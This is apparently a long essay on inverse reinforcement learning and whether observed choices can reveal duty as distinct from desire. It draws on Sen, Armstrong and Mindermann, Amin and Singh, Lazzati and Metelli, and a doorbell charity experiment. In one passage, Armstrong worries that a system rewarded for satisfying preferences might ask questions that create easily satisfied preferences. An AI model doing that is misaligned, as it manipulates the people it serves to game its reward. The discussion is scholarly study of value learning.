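Too many reward functions fitted Marta's replacement rates, but a polite dinner guest can make choices that fit no reward function based only on what she ends up with.

### One guest, two menus

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) describes a guest who politely leaves the last apple in a fruit basket but takes one when there are two.

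| What is in the basket | Her options | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| One apple | nothing ($x$), the apple ($y$) | $x$ |
| Two apples | nothing ($x$), the apple ($y$), another apple ($z$) | $y$ |

These choices break a condition that economists call contraction consistency, or condition α, under which someone who picks an option from a menu must still pick it when other options are removed. The guest picks $y$ from the menu of three but $x$ from the menu of two, which still contains $y$. A utility over outcomes would need $u(x) > u(y)$ to explain the first evening and $u(y) > u(x)$ to explain the second.

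A learner that allows for noise won't detect a contradiction in the guest's choices, but it will misjudge her preferences. Suppose the guest, Clara, takes an apple on 12% of evenings when only one is left and on 88% of evenings when there are two. A Boltzmann learner observes equal numbers of both kinds of evening and records each choice only as "apple" or "nothing". Its best estimate is that an apple is worth −0.35 to her, which means she mildly dislikes apples. It predicts that she will take one on 41% of the one-apple evenings and 59% of the two-apple evenings.

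Describing the act more fully fixes the problem. With a separate term for taking the last one, the learner estimates that an apple is worth 1.3 to Clara and that taking the last one subtracts 3.3, which matches both rates exactly. It can also make a reasonable prediction about the last slice of cake.

But a learner that can redescribe outcomes without restriction can fit any behaviour. If "an apple from a basket of two on a Tuesday" can have its own utility, so can every other option on every other occasion, and no behaviour could count against the model. Somebody has to decide beforehand which differences between menus are allowed to matter. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking beyond them to the person's objectives, values or norms.

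A broken consistency condition doesn't necessarily indicate a duty either. In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the example of a diner who orders salmon when the only alternative is steak, but switches to steak on hearing that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. He switches because he infers from the longer menu that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak, not out of good manners.

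Clara may also be leaving the last apple because another guest would enjoy it, or because she doesn't want to look greedy. A waiver from the other guest would help to separate duty from concern, and privacy would rule out the fear of looking greedy, as with Ines. It would also help if the only other guest couldn't eat apples because of an allergy, since concern for him would then give her no reason to leave the last one, though a rule against taking it might.

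### Sympathy and commitment

Sen had been unhappy for some time with inferring utility directly from choice. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) pointed out that if choosing $x$ over $y$ is all it takes to "prefer" $x$, and utility is just a number that represents preference, then any consistent person will appear to be maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. He noted that Joseph Butler was already arguing against this approach in his sermons of 1726.

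Sen wanted finer distinctions among motives. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists the three he used as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Sympathy* means that another person's welfare affects your own, as when hearing about torture makes you feel sick. You show *commitment* if hearing about it makes you feel no worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. A committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for her, which Sen considered a choice against her own preference.

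*Rational Fools* also describes two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy politely tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which he would have taken himself. "The smaller one, of course", he says, and the second boy replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. If sympathy would have led the first boy to take the small apple, the second boy is right, because the first has the apple he wanted and his friend has the better one. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken the small one out of commitment, and would have minded. If he had chosen first and taken the small apple, that choice alone would not have shown whether he acted from sympathy or commitment.

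Sympathy counts as a desire in the sense used for Ines and Hanna, and their duties count as commitments. Commitment is broader than duty, because a person can be committed to ending the torture of strangers who could not release him from any duty.

Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that commitment differs from sympathy in the reason that moves the person, whatever effect she expects on her own welfare. Sen called action from sympathy "egoistic" because the sympathetic person is pleased when others are pleased, but it doesn't follow that she acts in order to be pleased. Somebody who keeps a commitment may also end up happier for it. That seems right, so measuring an agent's happiness is not enough to tell whether she acted from duty or desire.

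Peacock's treatment of uncertainty suggests another test, though he doesn't propose it as one. When someone tries to help another person and may not succeed, her expected gain through sympathy is the gain from success multiplied by the chance of success. Suppose Hanna's father begins to sleep through half of her visits. Her company is then worth half as much in expectation. If she visits out of concern, her utility for a visit falls from 2 to 0.5, and the share of Sundays she visits falls from 88% to 62%. If she thinks she owes him the visit whether or not he wakes up, she will still go on 88% of Sundays. The test fails if she thinks she owes him company rather than just a visit.

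### Does anyone choose against preference?

Sen's claim that commitment goes against preference drew two objections in 2005. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argued that Sen was using "preference" too narrowly. For Hausman, a preference is a person's ranking of her options after considering everything she thinks relevant, including her duties. If Clara leaves the apple because taking it would be rude, she prefers to leave it. Her manners helped form that preference, so they can't also override it.

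IRL needs this notion of preference, since the reward that a learner infers reflects whatever moved the person. But it makes preference a poor guide to what is good for her, as Hausman accepts. In his later work, preferences are evidence about a person's welfare only when she is concerned with her own interests and judges them well. So the assistant that booked Hanna's Wednesdays could be right about her preferences in Hausman's sense, as they stood on Sundays, and still have no reason to think that a visit does her any good.

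Philip Pettit objected that it is hard to understand how a commitment could displace a person's goals altogether, so that she acts intentionally on a goal that isn't hers. Any intentional action seems to serve some goal of the agent's, even if it is only the goal of doing as she was asked. He could make sense of a commitment that changes her goals, so that she comes to want the household to run smoothly and acts on that.

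Sen went on defending the stronger claim. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009) he imagines an airline passenger enjoying the sun in a window seat, whose neighbour asks him to pull down the shade so that he can play a computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a silly waste of time but pulls the shade down anyway. Sen holds that the passenger has let his neighbour pursue a goal without making it his own. Pettit could answer that the passenger has the goal of being a considerate neighbour, and I doubt that any record of when passengers raise and lower their shades would settle which of them is right. A learner doesn't need to settle it as long as it correctly infers the conditions under which the passenger keeps the shade down. He should raise it again if the neighbour says he needn't have bothered, but a learner that attributes to him a liking for dark cabins or computer games will predict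 that he leaves it down.

### Whose promise gets broken

Both the passenger and Clara are concerned with what they themselves do. Their reasons are agent-relative, as Hanna's was. Promises show most clearly what a learner loses by ignoring such reasons.

In an invented example, Omar has promised Lise a lift at six o'clock. Two of his friends have promised lifts to other people and are about to skip them to watch a football match. If Omar visits his friends at six, he can talk them both into keeping their word, but he will have to leave Lise waiting. Omar thinks he should pick her up. In a second case, only Omar's own promises are at stake. His car is failing, and the garage's only free slot is at six. If he picks Lise up, the car will break down and he will have to break two other promises next week.

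| | Utility counting everyone's broken promises | Utility counting only Omar's |
|---|---|---|
| Friends: he picks Lise up | −2 | 0 |
| Friends: he leaves her waiting | −1 | −1 |
| Garage: he picks Lise up | −2 | −2 |
| Garage: he leaves her waiting | −1 | −1 |

Under a utility that counts everyone's broken promises, Omar should leave Lise waiting for the sake of his friends' passengers. That is the wrong verdict for someone who thinks he owes Lise the lift. If he picks her up on 88% of such occasions, although this results in one more broken promise than leaving her waiting, a Boltzmann learner restricted to this count will infer that each broken promise is worth +2 to him. An assistant that relied on this estimate would help his friends get to the match because they would then break their promises to their passengers.

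A utility that counts only Omar's own broken promises gives the right answer in the friends case. In the garage case, it still favours breaking one promise today to avoid breaking two next week. Some people would agree and ring Lise to apologise. Others think they may not break a promise due now in order to keep later ones. To match their view, the utility would have to count only the promises Omar breaks today, and tomorrow count only those he breaks then. A learner that assumes one fixed reward function could imitate this only by inferring that he hardly cares about next week.

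Robert Nozick proposed a different structure in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of reducing rights violations overall. Applied to Omar, a side constraint removes "leave Lise waiting" from his options before he compares the rest, so he picks her up in both cases. Nozick saw that a goal could imitate this by giving infinite negative weight to "my doing" the forbidden thing, but he dismissed the idea as gimmicky. It is also brittle for a learner, because under the Boltzmann rule an infinite weight means that Omar never leaves anyone waiting, and a single lapse refutes the model. A finite weight allows for lapses, but it also implies that a good enough football match would justify leaving Lise waiting.

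### Turning duties into utilities

Philosophers call the general version of this move *consequentializing*. James Dreier argued in 1993 that a moral theory built on duties can be rewritten as a ranking of outcomes, provided the ranking may differ between agents. In the method Douglas Portmore later gave, the ranking reflects whatever the theory says makes an act right or wrong. If it is wrong for Omar to break his promise even to prevent two other breaches, the outcome in which he breaks it ranks lower for him than the one in which he keeps it. The rewritten theory permits and forbids the same acts as the original.

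Campbell Brown set limits to this in *Consequentialize This* (2011). On his definition, a consequentialist theory must meet three conditions, and he describes theories that fail each one.

One condition is that all agents share a single ranking. Omar's duty fails this condition because he and Lise each rank their own breaches lowest. Dreier and Portmore allow rankings to differ, so the disagreement here is partly over what counts as "consequentialism". It doesn't affect a learner that fits a separate reward function to each person.

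The condition that there are no moral dilemmas matters more for a learner. Suppose Omar has carelessly promised lifts to both Lise and Tom at six. Some theories hold that whatever he does will be wrong. But a ranking of two options always has at least one at the top, so it makes at least one of them permissible. If he drives Lise, a utility function can represent this as the better choice, but it can't represent that he has wronged Tom. Omar may ring Tom that evening and offer to drive him all next week, and a learner that assumes he simply chose the best option will have trouble explaining the offer.

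Brown calls the remaining condition dominance. It requires the verdicts on different menus to fit into one ranking. Clara's choices don't meet this condition unless the description of the outcome includes the fact that she would be taking the last apple.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *What Matters and How It Matters* (2017), represent a moral theory in two parts that a utility function combines. One part specifies which properties of the options matter in a given situation, and the other ranks bundles of those properties. In Clara's case the properties are "gets an apple" and "takes the last one". She ranks getting an apple that isn't the last above getting no apple, and getting no apple above taking the last one. "Takes the last one" is a relation between an option and the menu, and the representation marks it as a relation instead of treating it as part of the outcome. Two theories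 can then give the same verdict on every act but for different reasons. Dietrich and List conclude that consequentializing preserves a theory's verdicts but may lose its reasons.

The same loss occurs in a learner that has fitted Clara perfectly. It knows that the last apple makes a difference of 3.3, but there are two ways to enter that figure:

- Burden: taking the last apple costs her 3.3, so her options at the one-apple table are worth −2 (take it) and 0 (leave it).
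- Pleasure: leaving the last apple for others gives her 3.3, so the same options are worth 1.3 and 3.3.

At a table with two apples, both versions give 1.3 for taking an apple and 0 for taking nothing. They therefore predict the same behaviour at either table, but differ over which table she would rather sit at. In the burden version, the best she can get is 1.3 with two apples and 0 with one, so she would rather avoid the table with one apple. In the pleasure version, she would rather sit there, because she can get 3.3 by leaving the single apple.

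Letting her choose her seat would help only if the analyst assumes that neither seat has a reward of its own. Otherwise a shaping term could cancel the difference, as it did for Marta's engines. A preference for the two-apple table would show that the last apple is a burden to her, but not that the burden is a duty, because a guest who is afraid of looking greedy could have the same preference.

### Is a duty one more thing that Omar wants?

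Followers of David Hume hold that a belief never moves anyone without a desire. Omar may believe that he owes Lise a lift, but the belief gets him into the car only because he wants to do what he owes. Michael Smith defended a modern version of this view in 1987. He argued that to be motivated is to have a goal, and that to have a goal is to be disposed to change the world to fit it. A desire is just a state of that kind, whereas a belief is a state we should give up if it doesn't fit the world.

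Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that recognising a duty can be enough to move someone, without help from a separate desire. Kant described a philanthropist whose grief has left him with no sympathy for others, but who goes on helping them because he thinks he ought to. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel explained how a Kantian can still say that this man "wants" to help. We can truly say that anyone who acts on purpose wanted to, but he may have had the desire only because he recognised a reason to act. In that case, saying that he wanted to help doesn't explain why he was moved to.

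Both sides therefore agree that Omar wants, in some sense, to pick Lise up, and both can accept the same utility function as a summary of his choices. The philanthropist's grief works like an experiment that removes only his sympathy. But if he goes on helping, the Humean will say that he still had a desire to do his duty. Kant thought that experience could never establish with certainty that anyone had acted purely from duty.

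The waiver test doesn't depend on who is right. Whether duty moves Omar directly or through a desire to do what he owes, it no longer gives him a motive to drive once Lise releases him. He stays at home unless he also likes driving or is worried about how she will get there.

In practice, it matters how a learner stores the motive. Suppose the drive has a reward of −1 for Omar. A learner might score a kept promise at +3, which makes the lift worth 2 and staying at home 0. Or it might score a broken promise at −3, which makes the lift worth −1 and staying at home −3. The difference is 2 in both cases, so he drives Lise on 88% of occasions. Now let an assistant make promises on his behalf. Under the +3 version, each new promise of a lift brings him a net gain of 2, so the assistant will fill his evenings with them. Under the −3 version, each new promise lowers his total reward by at least 1,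 so the assistant will make one only if it brings him something else. Humeans can adopt either version, since one can want to keep promises or want not to break them, and the record of lifts fits both.

Losing a duty also differs from losing the motive to fulfil it. Omar might be delighted if Lise let him off, but he may well refuse a pill that would stop him caring about the promise while she still waits at the kerb, because he would still owe her the lift. Bob, the smoker who wishes he didn't smoke, would presumably take a pill that removed his craving. A Humean can describe Omar's refusal as a desire about his desires, and *Rational Fools* represents such desires with a ranking of preference rankings, which a person can use to say which preferences he would rather have. But a record of who got a lift includes neither the offer of release nor the pill, so a utility fitted to that record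 can predict every journey without showing which of the two Omar would accept.

### Should an assistant aim at preferences?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton take these difficulties as a reason to change what AI systems aim at. They criticise *preferentism*, their name for the views that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of everyone. They hold that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a model ought to learn the evaluative concepts that go into a choice. In Clara's case, the model would need to learn what counts as rude.

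They also doubt that a single number can represent everything a person values. Saying that good manners are worth 3.3 to Clara and an apple 1.3 assumes that she weighs the two on a common scale, and some people may refuse to weigh a promise against a pleasant evening. The paper therefore restricts reward learning to narrow tasks and to settings in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. It lists technical alternatives, including utilities with several components and "reward machines", which keep track of what has happened. Omar's case requires keeping track of the past, because whether he wrongs Lise at six depends on what he told her last Tuesday.

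For systems that do more than a narrow task, the paper proposes replacing preferences as the target with standards suited to the system's social role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. For example, Omar's assistant might learn that he would be glad to stop giving Lise a lift. If it only served his preferences, and had missed how he feels about deceiving people, it might send her a plausible excuse. A good human assistant would offer to ask her whether she still needs the lift.

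A defender of preferences can answer as Hausman answered Sen. If Omar's preferences include everything he cares about, they already include his objection to lying to Lise, and the assistant's mistake was to learn them badly. This reply is stronger against the claim that preferences leave out duties than as a defence of using preferences as a target. An all-inclusive preference for driving Lise is the same whether Omar would welcome a release or resent it, and the assistant needs to know which before it offers to ask her. The reply also doesn't help Lise if Omar happens not to mind lying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as relatively brief and don't claim to have settled any of these points.

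The people affected by a system can't negotiate every decision it makes. To address this problem, Zhi-Xuan, Franklin, Sydney Levine and others propose in *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) that AI systems approximate the agreements that reasonable parties would reach, using quick rules of thumb for easy cases and more effort for hard ones. Under this scheme, Lise's claim to the lift would count even if Omar gave it no weight, and the assistant would have to estimate whether she would let him off.

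## The button-pressing agent and the limits of observation

The tests proposed for Ines, Hanna and Omar depend on what a person would do if something changed. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every such case couldn't work out what she values without first assuming something about how rational she is.

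### Three stories about one agent

Armstrong starts with an agent called H, which is much simpler than a person. H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and an outsider can press a third, X. H is programmed only to start by pressing B(0) every turn, switch to its other button each time the outsider presses X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

Armstrong lists three plausible rewards for H and gives a story for each. The last column shows what H would score in a ten-turn run if the outsider pressed X once, after the sixth turn.

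| H gets a point for | What X does in the story | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| each press of B(0) | performs "coercive brain surgery" on H | 6 |
| each press of B(1) | releases H from "annoying social obligations" | 4 |
| each press of B(0) before X, and of B(1) after it | switches which button gives H pleasure | 10 |

In the surgery story, H does what it wants for six turns and is then forced to do something else. In the obligations story, H wanted to press B(1) all along but made its first six presses out of duty. Both stories imply the same behaviour by H for any sequence of presses of X, and nothing in the program is evidence for one over the other.

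Pressing X looks much like a waiver. When Hanna's father released her from the Sunday visits, the observer knew it was a release because people understand that such words end an obligation. An observer who knew only that the telephone rang and that Hanna then stopped visiting couldn't tell whether her father had released her, somebody had threatened her, or her tastes had changed.

One commenter under Armstrong's post objected that H is simpler than even a thermostat, which at least measures the temperature of the room. The general argument applies equally to people, though H may be too simple to want anything.

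### Many planners, many rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*. It includes all of a person's reasoning, biases and lapses, and the Boltzmann rule is one example. If $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward and $\pi$ the person's policy, a pair $(p, R)$ is *compatible* with the person when

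$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly and wants to infer both the planner $p$ and the reward $R$. But any reward can be part of a compatible pair, because we can pair it with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward it is given.

Three compatible pairs are particularly easy to construct. For Hanna they would be:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about Hanna |
|---|---|---|
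| Fully rational (takes the action with the highest reward) | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted every visit she made and every Sunday she missed |
| Fully anti-rational (takes the action with the lowest reward) | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always did the thing she least wanted to do |
| Indifferent (ignores the reward) | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and visits anyway |

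Whenever a sensible planner and a reward fit Hanna's behaviour, the same reward with its sign reversed also fits when combined with a planner that minimises its reward.

An assistant that can't rule out any reward can guarantee little about how well it will do. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) about *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most any policy could have earned. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

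### Why the simplest pair is not the right one

The pairs in the table look contrived, and scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong says he once thought this might work here too. He and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. The argument that it fails has four steps:

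1. Anyone with a compatible pair can get the policy from it with one short instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone with the policy can build each pair in the table by adding a few lines of code. For the rational pair, these lines give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and then choose the action with the highest reward.
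3. The pairs in the table are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. A sensible pair also has to record which of the person's actions were mistakes, and how bad they were. This takes extra code, so the sensible pair is probably longer.

A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program. If the sensible account of Hanna needs only 20 bits more than the indifferent one, the prior favours the indifferent account by about a million to one. Observing her for longer can't reduce these odds, because both accounts predict everything she does.

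The fourth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one, an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2004), the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A sensible planner must include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The mirror-image pair doesn't need the conjecture, because reversing a planner and a reward takes only two minus signs.

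The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one can use the indifferent pair in some situations and the rational pair in the rest. Rohin Shah, who introduced the republished post, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He takes it as suggestive but not conclusive evidence that the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models would fail too.

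### Duty in the reward or in the planner

For someone like Hanna, the difficulty doesn't depend on contrived pairs. Suppose the waiver test has shown that she visits her father out of duty, so that she goes on 88% of ordinary Sundays and 27% of Sundays after a release. Two accounts still fit:

- Duty in the reward: the trip is worth −1 to her and doing what she owes is worth +3. Apart from some noise, she chooses rationally.
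- Duty in the planner: the trip is worth −1 to her, and that is all the reward there is. Her planner adds 3 to any action she thinks she owes before she chooses, much as a bias would.

The second account resembles the obligations story about H. Both accounts give the same rates before and after a release, and in any other situation, but they differ on how well her life is going. She averages 1.76 per ordinary Sunday out of a possible 2 if the duty is in the reward. If it is in the planner, she averages −0.88 when she could have had 0, so nearly nine Sundays in ten are mistakes.

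An assistant acting on the first account would protect Hanna's visits, while one acting on the second would try to free her from them, like the designer who treated her duty as noise. The waiver test can show that duty motivates Hanna, but not whether an assistant should help her by serving that duty or by correcting for it.

### Ruling out the absurd

The main objection in the discussion of Armstrong's post was that simplicity is only one of many assumptions an observer could make. One commenter described picking up a knife and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. The anti-rational pair implies that he wanted to stab himself, and the indifferent pair implies that he didn't care, so a single obvious judgement about what he wanted seems to eliminate both. A few more judgements like this might eliminate most of the harmful rewards.

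Armstrong replied that excluding particular rewards is easy. Assuming that people have preferences and are neither always rational nor always anti-rational already excludes all three pairs in the table. But a vast number of other pairs remain, and many are simpler than the right one. He thought that adding examples until only the right reward was left would in effect be writing that reward by hand. The commenter answered that Armstrong was too impressed by the failure of simplicity because he had expected it to work, and that the failure of one natural assumption is little evidence about the others.

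That seems a fair reply to the general claim, but it helps less with telling duty from desire. Both accounts of Hanna pass the sandwich test, and people sincerely believe accounts of both kinds about themselves and their relatives.

Another commenter suggested a stronger assumption, that a person's behaviour earns much more of her reward than random behaviour would. This favours putting Hanna's duty in the reward. If it were in the planner, tossing a coin each Sunday would earn her −0.5 on average, which is better than the −0.88 she gets now. But the same reasoning would imply that Bob, who is sure he would relapse if he stopped smoking, values cigarettes. People can do worse than chance by their own standards in one part of life, and the observer was trying to find out whether duty is such a part for Hanna.

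### Asking Hanna

People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*, and no amount of observation could establish them.

One such assumption is that a person's thoughts are a guide to her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She might want his money and have worked out from the cards that she is likely to win. Or she might be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both motives. If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the names in the code mean what they appear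 to mean.

Armstrong told his critic that he wanted to make IRL work despite the theorem, and in June 2019 he set out a plan to do so. He proposed looking for preferences in people's mental models, where they compare two situations that differ in one respect, as in "I wish I was rich". The usual way to bring out such a comparison is to ask a short hypothetical question that doesn't put the person in an unusual state of mind. He would then weight the answers and combine them into one utility function, raising or lowering the weights according to people's views about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous.

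It would be useful to ask Hanna whether she thinks she made a mistake on the Sundays when she would rather have stayed at home. If she says yes, that suggests the duty belongs in the planner, and if she says no, in the reward. The plan would also record that she wants to visit her father *herself*, since it separates preferences about one's own identity from preferences about the world. But it doesn't directly separate moral preferences from others, so the final utility function could give her visits the right weight without showing that they were a duty.

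Her answer is also behaviour. A complete policy includes how she would answer any question, so the anti-rational pair predicts her answers as accurately as her visits. Her answers are evidence about her motives only if the observer assumes she usually describes them correctly. Armstrong accepts this, and says we choose to count such mental comparisons as preferences.

That assumption is shaky. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Schuman and Ludwig (1983), who found that question order can change how people assess their own values. When Slovic and Tversky (1974) argued with participants about which choice in an experiment was rational, some participants changed their minds. Armstrong also worries that asking about a preference can create it, and that a system rewarded for satisfying preferences might ask questions that produce ones that are easy to satisfy. Duty adds another difficulty, because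 a daughter who thinks she owes her father a visit may also feel obliged to say she enjoys it.

### Letting the observer choose the environment

Other researchers have had more success by changing the agent's surroundings. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity concerns only the scale of the rewards and any constant added to all of them, such as Marta's wage. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because the observer hasn't seen the agent in enough different environments, and the right experiments can remove it.

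They prove this for an observer who can decide where every action leads. Suppose there are eight situations the agent could be in. In each experiment, the observer pairs up the remaining candidates for the best situation and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other, which halves the number of candidates. Three experiments find the best situation, and three more find the worst. For each of the other six, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst. If it is indifferent when the chance of the worst is 30%, the situation is worth 70% of the way from worst to best. Seven rounds of adjusting the odds find the point of indifference to within 1% for all six situations at once, so 13 experiments recover the whole reward apart from its units. They also remove the ambiguity that shaping terms caused in Marta's engine records.

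Amin and Singh consider such complete control unrealistic, so they also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. With a single maze, even the best standard method they tried misestimated the reward on some square by more than 5, when the highest reward was 10. They report that choosing each new maze to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible was an effective way to find the true one.

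The proof assumes an agent that always acts optimally and has a fixed reward for being in each situation. Hanna may violate both conditions. Her duty is to perform an action, and an experimenter who changes the consequences of her actions may also change what she owes. If she has promised to visit, accepting a gamble over whether she gets there might count as breaking her word. She could then refuse gambles that would be worth taking whatever values were assigned to the situations themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann add that observing the agent in more environments need not help when it may be irrational. The two accounts of Hanna's duty predict the same behaviour in every maze.

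### Acting without knowing the reward

Skalse and Abate think researchers should expect some ambiguity that can't be removed, and that outside very narrow domains every behavioural model will be somewhat misspecified. Their theory of how much misspecification IRL can tolerate covers agents that choose optimally, agents that follow the Boltzmann rule, and agents that trade some reward for randomness, but it doesn't cover environments with constraints. They also cite encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model caused smaller ones. A model that includes duty might therefore be useful even if it puts the duty in the wrong place.

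Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what a system should do with the set of rewards it can't exclude, which they call the *feasible set*. Most existing methods pick one of these rewards more or less arbitrarily and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss.

Suppose Hanna's assistant has narrowed the value of an ordinary Sunday visit to two possibilities, +2 if duty is in the reward or −1 if duty is in the planner, with a free Sunday worth 0. If it assumes −1 and keeps her Sundays free, she may lose 2 a week. If it assumes +2 and books every visit, she may lose 1 a week. The robust choice is to book two visits every three weeks on average, which limits the expected loss to 0.67 a week under either account. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining loss the *uninformativeness*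 of the data for the task.

If the task were to report a single reward, the robust answer would be the midpoint, 0.5, which neither account supports. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can happen in general and call it counterintuitive. Visiting two weeks in three is a similar compromise that would suit Hanna under neither account. When the worst-case loss is too high, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback if possible. The assistant would have to ask Hanna and decide how far to believe her answer.

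## Social pressure and the collector at the door

Economists who study charity have tried testing people's motives without relying on their answers. They give people a chance to avoid a request for money and see who does.

Suppose a student collecting for a children's hospital rings Nadia's bell, and Nadia gives $10. She may have been glad to help, or she may have hated the thought of turning the student away. Her gift shows only that she preferred giving to refusing. Now suppose she had known the day before when the student would call. She would have had a reason to be at home if she wanted to give, but a reason to go out or ignore the bell if she gave only because refusing was unpleasant.

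### A flyer on the doorknob

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, ran this test on 7,668 households in towns around Chicago. Their collectors asked for money for either La Rabida, a well-liked local children's hospital, or an out-of-state hurricane research centre that few residents knew. Some households had no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit. Some flyers also had a box to tick if the household didn't want to be disturbed, and collectors didn't knock if it was ticked. The researchers assigned these treatments to streets at random.

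If people gave only because they wanted to, both flyers should have led more of them to open the door, and nobody should have ticked the box. If they gave only under pressure, fewer people should have opened the door and given after either flyer, and fewest after the one with the box, because ticking it is easier than going out to avoid the collector. The table gives the results as shares of all households, adjusted for the collector, date, hour and neighbourhood.

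| | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: opened the door | 41.3% | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Hospital: gave | 7.2% | 7.0% | 5.2% |
| Hurricane centre: opened the door | 41.7% | 38.1% | 32.8% |
| Hurricane centre: gave | 4.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% |

About one in nine households given the box ticked it. The plain flyer hardly changed giving, as one would expect if some willing donors stayed in and about as many reluctant ones stayed away. With the box, giving fell by 2 percentage points, almost entirely in gifts of $10 or less.

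The evidence on door-opening is stronger than the evidence on giving. The 2-point fall in giving is significant at the 5% level only when the researchers pool the two charities. Before adjustment, more households gave to the hospital when the flyer had the box (7.9%) than when there was no flyer (6.8%). The adjustment is reasonable, since the researchers didn't run every treatment in every period, but the result depends on it.

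People might also avoid a collector because they dislike talking to strangers, even if they would happily support the charity. DellaVigna and colleagues reply that such people could have given by post or online, and only one household in the study did. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by the researchers' estimates, about half of the donors were glad of the visit, yet the willing donors who happened to be out didn't send cheques either. The researchers respond more persuasively to the suggestion that the flyers made the charities look less worthy, arguing that a worse opinion of the charity should have reduced large gifts too.

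The box may also have led some people to give more. *It's me again… Ask Avoidance and the Dynamics of Charitable Giving* describes a laboratory experiment in which an option to avoid repeated requests didn't lower donations, apparently because people were grateful for it and gave more in return. If gratitude also raised donations in Chicago, the fall in giving there understates the effect of pressure.

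### Altruism and pressure as two numbers

To measure the motives in dollars, DellaVigna and colleagues fitted a model of what a household gains or loses by opening the door. In the version they estimated, the utility of giving $g$ dollars to the collector is, up to a constant,

$$U(g) = -g + a\,\ln(\Gamma + g) - S\,\max(0,\ 10 - g)$$

$a$ measures altruism and varies between people. It covers both concern for the charity and the pleasure of giving, because the experiment wasn't designed to separate them. $\Gamma$ sets how quickly that benefit tails off as the gift grows. $S$ is the social pressure the donor feels for each dollar her gift falls short of $10, and she feels it only if she faces the collector. Refusing her outright therefore lowers the donor's utility by $10S$.

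For the hospital, the researchers estimated $\Gamma$ at 10.6 and the cost of refusing at $3.75. The table applies these figures to six invented people, and its last column compares being visited with being out.

| Altruism $a$ | Would give without pressure | Gives at the door | Value of the visit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | −$3.75 |
| 9 | $0 | $3.80 | −$3.37 |
| 12 | $1.40 | $8.60 | −$2.00 |
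| 14 | $3.40 | $10 | −$0.70 |
| 18 | $7.40 | $10 | +$1.96 |
| 30 | $19.40 | $19.40 | +$11.81 |

Nadia gave $10. She could have an altruism of 14 and wish she had missed the student, or an altruism of 18 and be glad of the visit.

Gifts above $10 show how altruism varies across households, because social pressure does not affect gifts of that size. Someone gives $g$ dollars in this range when their altruism $a$ equals $\Gamma + g$. With $\Gamma = 10.6$, the share of people who would give more than $20 is the share whose altruism exceeds 30.6. The researchers estimate that about three-quarters of households had no altruism towards either charity.

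The main evidence for $S$ is that households open the door less often when they get a flyer. To convert that drop into dollars, the researchers sent surveyors to another 11,900 households and varied the survey's length and pay. When a flyer announced a five-minute survey, 38.5% of households opened the door if it was unpaid and 44.3% if it paid $10. Using all the data, the researchers estimated that only 34% of households noticed and remembered a flyer, and that those households opened the door 4 percentage points less often for each dollar they would have paid to avoid a visit.

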